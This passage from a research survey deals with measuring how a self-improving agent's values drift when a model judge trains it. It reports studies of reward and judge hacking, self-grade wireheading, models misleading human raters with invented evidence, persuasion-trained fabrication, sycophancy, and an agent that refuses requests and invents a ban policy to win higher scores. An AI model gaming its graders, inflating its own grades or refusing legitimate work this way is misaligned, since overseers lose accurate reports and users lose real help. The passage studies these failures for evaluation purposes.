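Another way to measure a model's values is to read what it writes about them. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six commercial models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each run started with an empty system prompt and an instruction telling the model to improve itself, make itself happier, or do whatever it liked. The model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Each model did three runs per instruction, for a total of 54.

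Stroganov classified the first and last prompts of each run and found honesty, clarity and curiosity among the values in most runs of every model. The wording in between was much less stable. A keyword count across all versions showed that in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four basic value terms (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A keyword measure would count helpfulness as lost, though the model may only have stopped mentioning it.

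Runs were normally limited to 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101, and its output still didn't state that it was finished. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, and in GPT-4o's improvement runs about 30% of the distinct words were new in each version. At version 50, the output described a remarkable evolution, although the model had mostly replaced labels such as "Enhanced" with others such as "Unbounded".

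To see whether such rewrites mattered, Stroganov generated fresh answers to the model's own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. A blind judge compared the answers in both orders. In all 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons, its verdict changed when the order changed, so it had no reliable preference. An index of word frequencies would have shown heavy drift throughout this run.

But the blind comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o's values stayed the same. The judge picked the better answer, and equally good answers can reflect different values. The persistence of "honesty" in the prompts is even weaker evidence, since a model can keep the word and behave less honestly. The runs also changed only the prompts, not the models' weights. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-modification, each model's later prompts resembled its own original answers more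 than those of any other model. The stability may simply come from having the same trained model write every version.

*Value Drifts* measures a model's stated values through its answers to questions on topics such as abortion, and tracks them as training changes the model's weights. It reports how far the model's mix of stances shifts and how early in training. Preference optimisation on two widely used preference datasets left the mix from the earlier fine-tuning stage almost unchanged. This method is closer to what an agent–judge experiment needs, but it still measures the opinions a model expresses rather than what it would do when making a decision.

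### Finding changes nobody thought to test

All these measures can miss a change that the researcher didn't anticipate. If a loop selects for risk-taking and the agent also becomes more willing to deceive, questions about money won't reveal the second change. The 2023 agenda included plans to address this problem, and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing so.

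The method groups a large bank of prompts by topic and collects answers from both versions of the model. For each group, a language model compares about 20 pairs of answers and describes a possible difference between the versions. A second model then scores how well new answers fit that description, with no labels showing which version wrote them. The method keeps a description only if the scores separate the two versions, with a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

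One test used Llama 3 8B after an editing technique had changed ten facts in it. A standard set of yes-or-no personality questions showed almost no change, but the comparison found that the edited model often strayed into politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because of which facts had been edited. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. The differences were fairly subtle, with average scores of 0.63 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

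*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) uses a simpler version. A language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, an algorithm clusters the lists, and each large cluster becomes a finding. The paper tests this on Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using 1,000 ordinary user prompts. The method correctly found that the fine-tuned model gave dangerous or unethical advice, though this appeared in only 3.4% of held-out pairs. It also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

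They were less successful with a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was a woman. The comparison showed that its answers were shorter and worse but did not reveal the assumption, which ordinary prompts rarely brought out. A method based on sparse autoencoders did not reveal it either. They also found that two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed mostly in format. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

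The prompts largely determine what these methods can find, and a language model has to separate changes in values from the far more common changes in length, layout and quality. The methods also tend to combine several differences into one description. They work best for finding possible value changes to test. Once a comparison suggests that an agent has become more willing to deceive, the researcher can write a fixed set of questions about deception and ask every saved version the same questions, including the first.

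### Reading preferences from activations

A model's internal activity might reveal a preference that its answers don't show. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that language models represent utilities internally. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a representation changes when the preference does.

In one study, researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It remained above 0.8 for topics left out of the probe's training.

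The probe also responded to changes in preference. When a prompt told Gemma that it adored cheese, the probe scored tasks about cheese higher, in line with the model's new choices. The probe normally scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones, but a prompt that gave Gemma an evil persona reversed this. The scores from a comparison probe that read only the text, through a separate model, did not reverse. Few measures of values have causal evidence as strong as this probe's. Adding its direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracting it for the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

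In a self-improvement loop, the same probe direction can mean different things at different times. The probe's correlation with the evil persona's utilities was only 0.24, although it still predicted them better than the normal assistant's preferences did. Most of these tests changed preferences through prompts and left the weights alone, whereas a loop changes the weights every round. If the reading from a round 0 probe changes in later rounds, the agent's preferences may have moved, or the agent may now represent them differently.

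It is better to keep the original probe and check its predictions against a fresh set of choices after each round than to retrain it each time. Retraining would keep the probe accurate but put each round's scores on a different scale. If the original probe's predictions get worse, its scores become a poor measure of how far the preferences have moved.

### A floor set by harmless training

Whichever measure researchers use, they need to decide how large a change has to be before it counts. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set such a rule for a benchmark for predicting whether a dataset will make a model misbehave after fine-tuning. They measured each kind of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions, sampled 20 answers to each, and recorded how often the model picked the one bad option. They counted an increase only if it passed two tests.

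The first criterion is statistical significance. A paired Wilcoxon test compares the model's rates before and after training, question by question, and has to give p < 0.05. With so many answers, however, very small changes can pass, and any fine-tuning shifts a model a little, even on astronomy.

For the second test, they fine-tuned each model on six harmless sets of questions and answers, covering education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. They measured how far each one moved the rate of bad answers. The change under study has to exceed

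floor = mean + K × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the six harmless changes. They chose K separately for each model, as the smallest multiplier that kept false alarms at or below 5% on harmless datasets left out of the calculation.

Suppose six harmless fine-tunes change an agent's gambling rate by 1, −1, 2, 0, 3 and 1 percentage points. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so with K = 3 the floor is about 5.2 points. A rise from 50% to 54% might well be statistically significant, but it would fail the second test, while a rise to 60% would pass.

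Using this in an agent–judge loop would require two changes. First, Chen and colleagues looked only for increases in misbehaviour, but a value can drift in either direction, so the loop needs a floor for each. Second, the harmless training should match the real training in method, amount and number of rounds, because values can drift further over ten rounds than over one. A loop whose judge picks answers at random would be a good control, since it goes through the same steps without favouring any value.

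Six harmless runs give only a rough floor. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats each of its five training paths with two additional seeds and reports the standard deviation across seeds, which is better than relying on one run. But with three runs, the range widens to about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, so a modest shift would be hard to establish.

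The two-part test can't make up for a poor measure. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but an audit of their behaviour in conversation found little benefit. Passing both parts of the test shows only that the answers to those questions really changed, and by more than harmless training would explain.

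### Why the measuring model should stay frozen

Many of these measures rely on a language model to score answers, compare versions or describe differences. If that model is the current agent, the self-improvement loop changes both the goals being measured and the model measuring them.

Suppose the agent rates how insecure its own code is, from 0 to 1. Over five rounds, it starts writing less secure code and also becomes more tolerant of insecure code. To separate the two changes, the researcher can have both the original model and the current one rate both sets of answers. With invented figures:

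| | Rated by the original model | Rated by the round-5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Round-5 answers | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If each model rates only its own answers, the score is 0.60 both times, so nothing seems to have changed. The original model's ratings show that the answers became 0.20 less secure. Reading across either row shows that the newer model is more lenient by the same amount. *Value dynamics* avoided this problem by using the agent's frozen base model to score the answers.

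Models aren't careful judges of their own changes either. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models justified or assessed their rewrites, and found no case of a model considering that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

If a frozen model overrates insecurity by the same amount every round, the error cancels out when the researcher compares rounds. The error won't cancel if the agent's language changes and the frozen model starts to misread it. Sullivan and Koller suggest that, after enough language drift, even models trained on the same tasks may not be able to follow each other's reasoning. A frozen model is therefore least reliable on the later rounds, when the agent's writing has changed most. Questions that the agent answers with a single letter reduce this risk, because a simple program can count the letters. Replacing the model with people doesn't fully solve the problem,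 because human evaluators' standards can drift too, as Sahoo and colleagues point out.

Freezing a model also requires having a copy of it. Stroganov had to leave Gemini-3 Pro out of the blind comparison because Google had stopped serving the base model by the time of the analysis. Using an open model with saved weights avoids this problem. Saving every answer from every round also helps, because a researcher who later finds a fault in the scorer can rescore the whole experiment with a better one without retraining any models.

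## Checking the judge against answers the loop never sees

A fixed set of questions can show that an agent gambles more often than it used to, but not whether its answers are any better. Inside the loop, the only measure of quality is the judge's score. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the score will rise whether the judge favours good advice or advice that only looks good. Because a rising score is therefore no evidence of improvement, a researcher needs held-out ground truth, meaning human ratings or checkable answers used only to audit the loop.

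### What "held out" requires

The audit answers must never appear in a prompt. A judge that has seen them will catch more mistakes than the judge used in training, so the audit would measure a judge the loop doesn't use. The answers must also stay out of all training, including the judge's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that tools for building model judges rarely separate the human labels used to tune a judge from those used to check it. If a researcher rewrites a rubric until the judge agrees with 100 human ratings, the researcher needs other ratings to measure how often the judge is right.

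Researchers can also spoil an audit by using it to pick a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the agent. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each right half the time, and the researcher tests each on its own 200 questions. Each result has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the highest of the ten scores will average about 55%. Reporting that score would make noise look like a five-point improvement. Researchers need one set of answers for choosing the best checkpoint and another for the final report.

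Researchers are strongly tempted to look at results early, but software can prevent it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of automatic checkers that sometimes pass wrong answers, used software to block any total of those wrong answers until the human author had signed the analysis plan.

### The hidden-anchor audit

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, audited a loop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The main runs used Qwen3-4B as both agent and judge. In each round, the agent wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge received the question and the answer, but no reference solution, and gave a score from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. DPO then trained the agent to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one. The "hidden anchor" was a program that compared the agent's final answers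 on 1,319 separate test questions with the dataset's solutions. Neither the agent nor the judge ever had access to those solutions.

After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three seeds, while accuracy had gone from 0.21 to 0.20. In five-round runs, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still didn't move.

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. It was 0.51 before any training, because the judge initially accepted 65% of wrong answers, and it ended at about 0.74. Roughly two-thirds of the final gap therefore came from the judge's initial leniency and one-third from the loop. An audit should start at round 0, because someone who audited only the last round would attribute the whole gap to training.

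Zhou also ran a control that rewarded exact matches with the correct answer and kept the algorithm and data the same. The gap shifted by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge caused the inflation, since preference training alone didn't produce it on the same questions.

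The wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy and slightly shorter than before, with bad arithmetic. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a separate study on GSM8K, also found that agents exploited model judges with ordinary wrong solutions. A researcher who looks only for strange text or obvious tricks would miss these answers.

An accuracy of 0.20 is far below what Qwen3-4B can do. Zhou deliberately kept it low by making the agent reply in a format that left no room for reasoning. When the models could reason, they got 76% to 88% right, and the gap shrank to about 0.1.

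### How large the gap can get

The gap depends on accuracy and on two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge's acceptances are the correct answers it doesn't reject plus the wrong ones it lets through:

acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

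Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, the gap is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. It reaches its maximum of 1 − accuracy when the judge accepts every answer, because the false-positive rate is then 1 and the false-negative rate is 0.

A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so no measurement of acceptance and accuracy on the same answers could violate this bound, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments could have refuted the claim that training pushes the gap between acceptance and accuracy close to the ceiling when accuracy is low. The main runs supported that claim, with the gap reaching 0.735 under a ceiling of 0.791. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the agent was right 89% of the time and the gap was slightly negative.

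Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, using a smaller audit of 128 questions and three seeds:

| Size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 8B | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 14B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The largest model has the smallest gap, but it also had the least room for one, since its accuracy of 0.39 capped the gap at 0.61. A strict judge wasn't reliable protection either. The 8B judge initially accepted 44% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of the four, but the same frozen judge accepted 93% of them after training. Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, did show a weaker effect, though.

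The results also depended on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as agent and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and didn't rise in the other two. A researcher who ran only one seed could easily have concluded that this model was safe.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer itself before scoring, but on 128 questions it still accepted 71.9% of the trained agent's wrong answers. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, and could accept the agent's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the agent's answer the whole time.

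A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that, so the judge that was supposed to recompute the answer must have been relying on the one it was shown.

Having the judge solve each problem without seeing the agent's answer also worked as a training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds. The new reward prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

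The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, Zhou had a judge pick from 16 candidate programs, with no training. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The independent judge may also benefit from a higher token limit, which in the Gemma runs was 2,048, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

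Experiments on values have a worse problem. If the judge writes down whether it would take the coin toss before it reads the agent's answer, rewarding a match would train the agent to share the judge's taste for risk, which is the pressure the experiment is meant to study.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

In Zhou's main runs, one model wrote and judged the answers, but DPO trained it only on the answers. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained a model on its grades as well. "Wireheading" means taking control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. If a model can always award itself full marks, it earns at least as much by doing so as by grading honestly, and more whenever its work is imperfect.

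The experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. Each run lasted 500 updates and used one of three reward schemes. In Control, the reward was an external score. In Honest, the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them has to come from whether the grade set the reward.

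On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. The average grade exceeded the external score by 0.92 in Selfgrade and by 0.55 in Honest. The 0.55 gap is hard to interpret because the external score was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so part of the gap probably comes from comparing two different scales. The additional 0.37 in Selfgrade is more convincing evidence that controlling the reward inflated the grades.

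Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make the certain reward of a top grade more attractive. If so, a model that grades its own answers to questions of value should be especially prone to inflation, and an exact-match program can't detect it on those questions.

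### What human raters add

No program can check whether advice to take a coin toss is reckless, so the ground truth has to come from people. The gap formula still works if "correct" means that people would accept the answer after proper consideration, but the experimenter has to decide which people to ask and how much consideration is enough.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared a judge with human raters in a loop that edited college application essays. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge, and its weights did not change. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and the author revised it. The researchers started from 23 essays and varied how many earlier versions each role could see, which produced 92 sequences per model. The 23 raters had degrees in the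 humanities or taught them, and had passed a trial round. Three raters scored each essay with the same rubric as the judge, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed and then levelled off, while human scores stalled and fell at the last revision. People agreed that the grammar kept improving, but not the ideas, detail or style. A copy of GPT-3.5 that was given one essay at a time, without the conversation, produced scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different amounts of the history. So a model that judges reasonably well outside the loop can judge poorly inside it, and testing the judge before the experiment wouldn't reveal this. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

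Human ratings exposed the problem in that study, but they would have hidden it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues trained one 7B model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgement. They then asked people to mark answers from before and after training as right or wrong. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer, the 10 programmers had ten minutes, and both groups were paid more for marking correctly. Both tasks had reliable answers, so the researchers could also check the raters' marks against them.

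| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human ratings of the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, though an experimenter with only the approval figures would have reported a clear improvement. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters hadn't become lazy. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

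Some recent studies use people only for small spot checks. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and text over four iterations and compared its early and late reasoning by hand on 20 examples. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) had two people check each of its model judges on 15 items. Checks this small can catch a badly broken judge, but they can't track a value that shifts by a few points per round.

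### A stronger model in place of people

Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers often use a larger "gold" model instead, including in the work that fits scaling laws to this problem. The gold model can rate every answer in every round. But it's only useful if it detects flaws the judge misses, and several results suggest that models miss many of the same flaws.

In Zhou's experiment, the agent learned errors that look right to language models in general. Zhou gave the agent's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in its training. Between the start and end of training, the share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only when all three agreed still passed at least 55% of the wrong answers after training.

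Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a gold model directly, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to score answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores and then served as judges for training. When a judge gave its score without reasoning, the agent eventually got top marks from the judge while the gold model's scores fell, so in this case checking against the gold model revealed that the judge's scores were misleading.

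When the judge reasoned before scoring, the gold model's scores rose as well, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B was getting high scores with a trick. Across 100 examples, it consistently refused the request, invented a policy that banned it, and added a note praising the refusal. The agent also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers rewrote the gold model's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but this didn't work, even though a person reading the outputs would notice the problem almost immediately.

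The gold model in that study wasn't fully held out, because the reasoning judges had trained on its written reasoning. Agents trained with judges that hadn't learned from that reasoning got low scores from the gold model. The agent may have picked up the gold model's weaknesses through the judge. But that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

Gold models can also disagree about the basic result. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) tested seven models in an ordinary mode and in one where they think continuously. The first model judge scored all seven higher in the continuous mode, but a judge from another model family scored all seven lower, and the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.07. Even when judges agree, they may both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges looked for cheating on machine-learning tasks and agreed on 93.6% of runs. A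 human reviewer disagreed with both judges on five of 23 difficult runs where they had agreed.

Text by human experts is sometimes a cheaper reference than new ratings. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had models write sections of academic papers and used the published originals as the reference. Ordinary model judges preferred the models' versions 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. If the experts wrote better, training on those verdicts would make the models' writing worse. The method assumes that the expert text is better, which is easier to defend for academic prose than for attitudes to risk.

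The main options compare as follows, with the cost of timed ratings based on Pan and colleagues' rate of $25 an hour:

| Ground truth | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Almost nothing per answer once solutions exist | Anything without a single right answer, including most values |
| People with three minutes per answer | About $1.25 per rating | Errors that take longer to find, and persuasive wrong answers |
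| Several experts with no time limit | Many times more | Errors beyond the experts, and real disagreement over values |
| A gold model | Computing time | Errors it shares with the judge, and tricks that work on models |

For an experiment on values, people should rate a random sample from every round that matters, and a gold model can help decide where to look more closely. Somebody should also read the outputs, which takes little effort and is how Liu and colleagues found the fake policies.

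### How many ratings an audit needs

Suppose people answer yes or no to the question "Is this sensible advice?", and the researcher wants to detect a drop from 50% to 45%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the drop, called 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula, which software such as *evalci* (2026) implements, gives the number of ratings needed for each version of the agent:

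n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.45, n is about 1,600. By the same formula, 15 ratings of each version would reliably detect only differences of about 50 points or more.

This assumes the raters are always right. If they are right 80% of the time, for good and bad answers alike, they say yes to 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones:

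observed rate = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

With these imperfect raters, a true rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, but a true rate of 45% is measured as 47%. The measured drop shrinks from five points to three, so the number of ratings needed per version (n) rises to about 4,400. At three minutes per rating and $25 an hour, comparing two versions would cost about $11,000, compared with $4,000 if the raters were perfect.

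A researcher who knows how often the raters are right can solve the equation for p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) correct for model judges' errors in a similar way, using a small sample with human labels. The correction turns the three-point drop back into five points, but it magnifies the noise too, so it doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed.

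Another way to save money is to combine a few human ratings with many scores from a model. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how far this can go. If people alone would need n* ratings, and the model's scores have a correlation of ρ with theirs, the number of human ratings can't fall below

n* × (1 − ρ²)

however many answers the model scores. With ρ² = 0.7, the 1,600 ratings could fall towards 480. The estimate stays valid even if the model is a bad judge, because a random sample of human ratings corrects it.

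The saving would mostly disappear in the kind of loop that needs an audit. The rates Zhou reports imply a ρ² between the judge's verdicts and the truth of about 0.08 before training and less than 0.01 after. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth including if ρ² is at least 0.4 and useless if it is below 0.2. Skipping the human ratings because the judge agreed well with people beforehand is also risky. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores gave false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

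The sample has to be random. The reviewers in *BAITBENCH* focused on hard cases, especially ones where the two judges disagreed. This is a good way to find mistakes, but the paper rightly doesn't treat the result as an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy.

### When raters disagree or give way to persuasion

The 80% figure may be too high. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. On one trial in five, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many defended the answer they had rejected. Their original choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those labels also contain errors, so the raters may have been more accurate than that. If they were right only 56.1% of the time, the audit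 would need more than 100,000 ratings per version.

When people disagree about values, often neither is wrong. One person may sensibly refuse a coin toss that another would sensibly take. The audit therefore needs to estimate the share of some population that would accept the answer, and having many raters helps more than having many ratings from each. Suppose 40 people give 40 ratings each, and ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The 1,600 ratings then estimate that share only about as precisely as 540 independent ones. If every rater sees answers from both versions of the agent, without knowing which is which, a generally lenient or strict rater affects both equally, which removes most of this problem.

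Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the agent gets better at persuading raters. Suppose the share of good answers falls from 50% to 45%. Raters still accept 80% of good answers, but they now accept 30% of bad answers, up from 20%. Approval rises from 50% to 52.5% even though the agent got worse. With 10,000 ratings per version, a researcher would wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that the agent had improved. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the share of bad answers that raters accepted rose even more, by 18 to 24 points.

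Training can encourage such persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in historical trials and rewarded them for moving a juror's belief towards conviction. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the models went from inventing about one claim per trial to inventing more than six. The juror was another model, so this doesn't show that people would have believed the claims. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, and the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. A judge that scores answers on how convincing they are gives the agent the same incentive.

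An audit can guard against some of this. To test whether the agent gambles too readily, the researcher can show raters its choice without its argument, although they then can't assess the reasoning. The researcher can also mix in questions with checkable answers, such as which of two bets pays more on average, and have people rate the current agent's answers to them in every round. If raters start accepting more of its wrong answers, their approval on the questions about values has probably become less reliable too.

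## Planting a known bias in the judge

An audit can show that a judge accepts bad answers, but not how much drift to expect, because nobody has a full list of an ordinary judge's preferences. A researcher can remove this uncertainty by planting a bias, or giving the judge a preference of known direction and strength. The researcher can then predict how far the agent's values should move and compare the prediction with the measured drift.

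Chemists check an assay in much the same way. They add 10 micrograms of lead to a water sample and see whether the reading rises by 10. If it rises by 8, the assay recovers 80% of what they added.

A shortfall is harder to interpret in a loop, because the loop may have failed to pass on the bias, or the measure may have failed to detect it. The researcher can check the measure alone by giving it a set of answers in which exactly 60% gamble. It also helps to count gambles among the answers the judge keeps, in the agent's new answers to the training prompts, and in its answers to the held-out questions. If only the last count fails to rise, the agent has probably learned something specific to the training prompts rather than a general preference for risk.

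### From a bonus to an expected drift

The simplest way to plant a bias is to have a program add a bonus, b, to the judge's score whenever an answer gambles. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a reward changes a model when training also penalises departures from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

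With the bonus, every gamble gets an extra factor of e^(βb). If the judge's other preferences have nothing to do with gambling, the rest cancels out:

new odds of gambling = old odds × e^(βb)

The odds are the number of gambles per cautious answer. If βb is 0.4, an agent that gambles half the time goes from odds of 1 to about 1.5, or a gambling rate of 60%. The same bonus would move an agent that gambles 90% of the time to 93%. A bonus of the same size for caution would move the first agent from 50% to 40%.

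The direction is certain here because every gamble gets the same bonus. Suppose instead that a judge scores every cautious answer 1, nine in ten gambles 0, and the remaining gambles 5. Gambles average only 0.5, so weak training makes them rarer. Strong training makes them more common, because e^(βr) grows so quickly that the few top-scoring gambles outweigh everything else. Shapira and colleagues point out that the direction can flip this way. A researcher who plants a bias by telling the judge in words to prefer gambles should therefore check how it scores a sample of answers before training starts.

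Their experiments tested sycophancy with several models, datasets and ways of injecting bias. The direction of the reward's bias, towards or away from agreeing with a user's false belief, predicted whether the model came to agree more or less often. This supports the forecast of the change's direction, but an amplification experiment also needs a good forecast of its size.

### Strength, sign and location

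The experiment should test several strengths of bias, because the effect may not be proportional to the strength. If Soubki and colleagues had tested only their two least accurate sets of suggestions, they would have missed the extreme sycophancy that appeared in some runs with more accurate suggestions.

One of the bias strengths should be zero, like the control with no suggestions in that experiment. Some drift will probably occur without a planted bias, because the judge already has preferences and training on any selected answers may change the agent.

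Reversing the planted bias helps separate its effect from the drift that would happen anyway. Suppose gambling rises by 16 points when the judge favours it and falls by 6 when the judge favours caution by the same amount. Half the difference, 11 points, is the effect of the planted bias. Half the sum, 5 points, is the drift that happens either way. The run with no planted bias should then also drift by about 5 points. If it doesn't, the loop responds more strongly in one direction than the other. *Value dynamics* ran a single test of this kind, reversing the judge halfway through a run.

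The researcher also has to decide whether the favoured trait should correlate with answer quality. If gambles are better argued than cautious answers, gambling will spread even under an unbiased judge. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues that rewarded only quality, a second trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively. A bias that is independent of quality is the easiest to interpret. A bias towards worse answers is also useful, because it shows how much quality the loop loses by optimising for the judge's preference.

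The researcher can instead plant the trait in the agent. This tests whether the loop strengthens or removes a preference the model already has, whereas planting it in the judge tests whether the loop passes on a new one.

### Amplification

If the judge rewards gambling, the agent will gamble more. In a single round, the experiment therefore mostly reproduces the drift the researcher planted, which limits what it can show but makes a planted bias useful for checking the measures. The researcher still can't tell from the bonus alone how its effect will build up over many rounds, which other values will change, or whether someone unaware of the bias would detect it.

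The build-up can be expressed as a ratio:

amplification = drift after n rounds / drift expected from one round repeated n times

A value of 1 means later rounds add nothing beyond what the first round would predict. A value above 1 means the loop strengthens its own effect, and a value below 1 means the effect weakens.

Suppose the gambling rate rises from 50% to 60% in one round and reaches 95% after five. Five rises of 10 points would make 50 points, and the actual rise was 45, so amplification appears to be 0.9. But this calculation treats the ceiling at 100% as if it were a weakening of the bias. Odds give a fairer comparison. The first round multiplied the odds of gambling by 1.5, and five such rounds would multiply them by 7.6, for a gambling rate of 88%. The agent did better than that, with odds of 19. On a logarithmic scale, where identical rounds add equal amounts:

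amplification = ln 19 / (5 × ln 1.5) = 2.94 / 2.03 = 1.45

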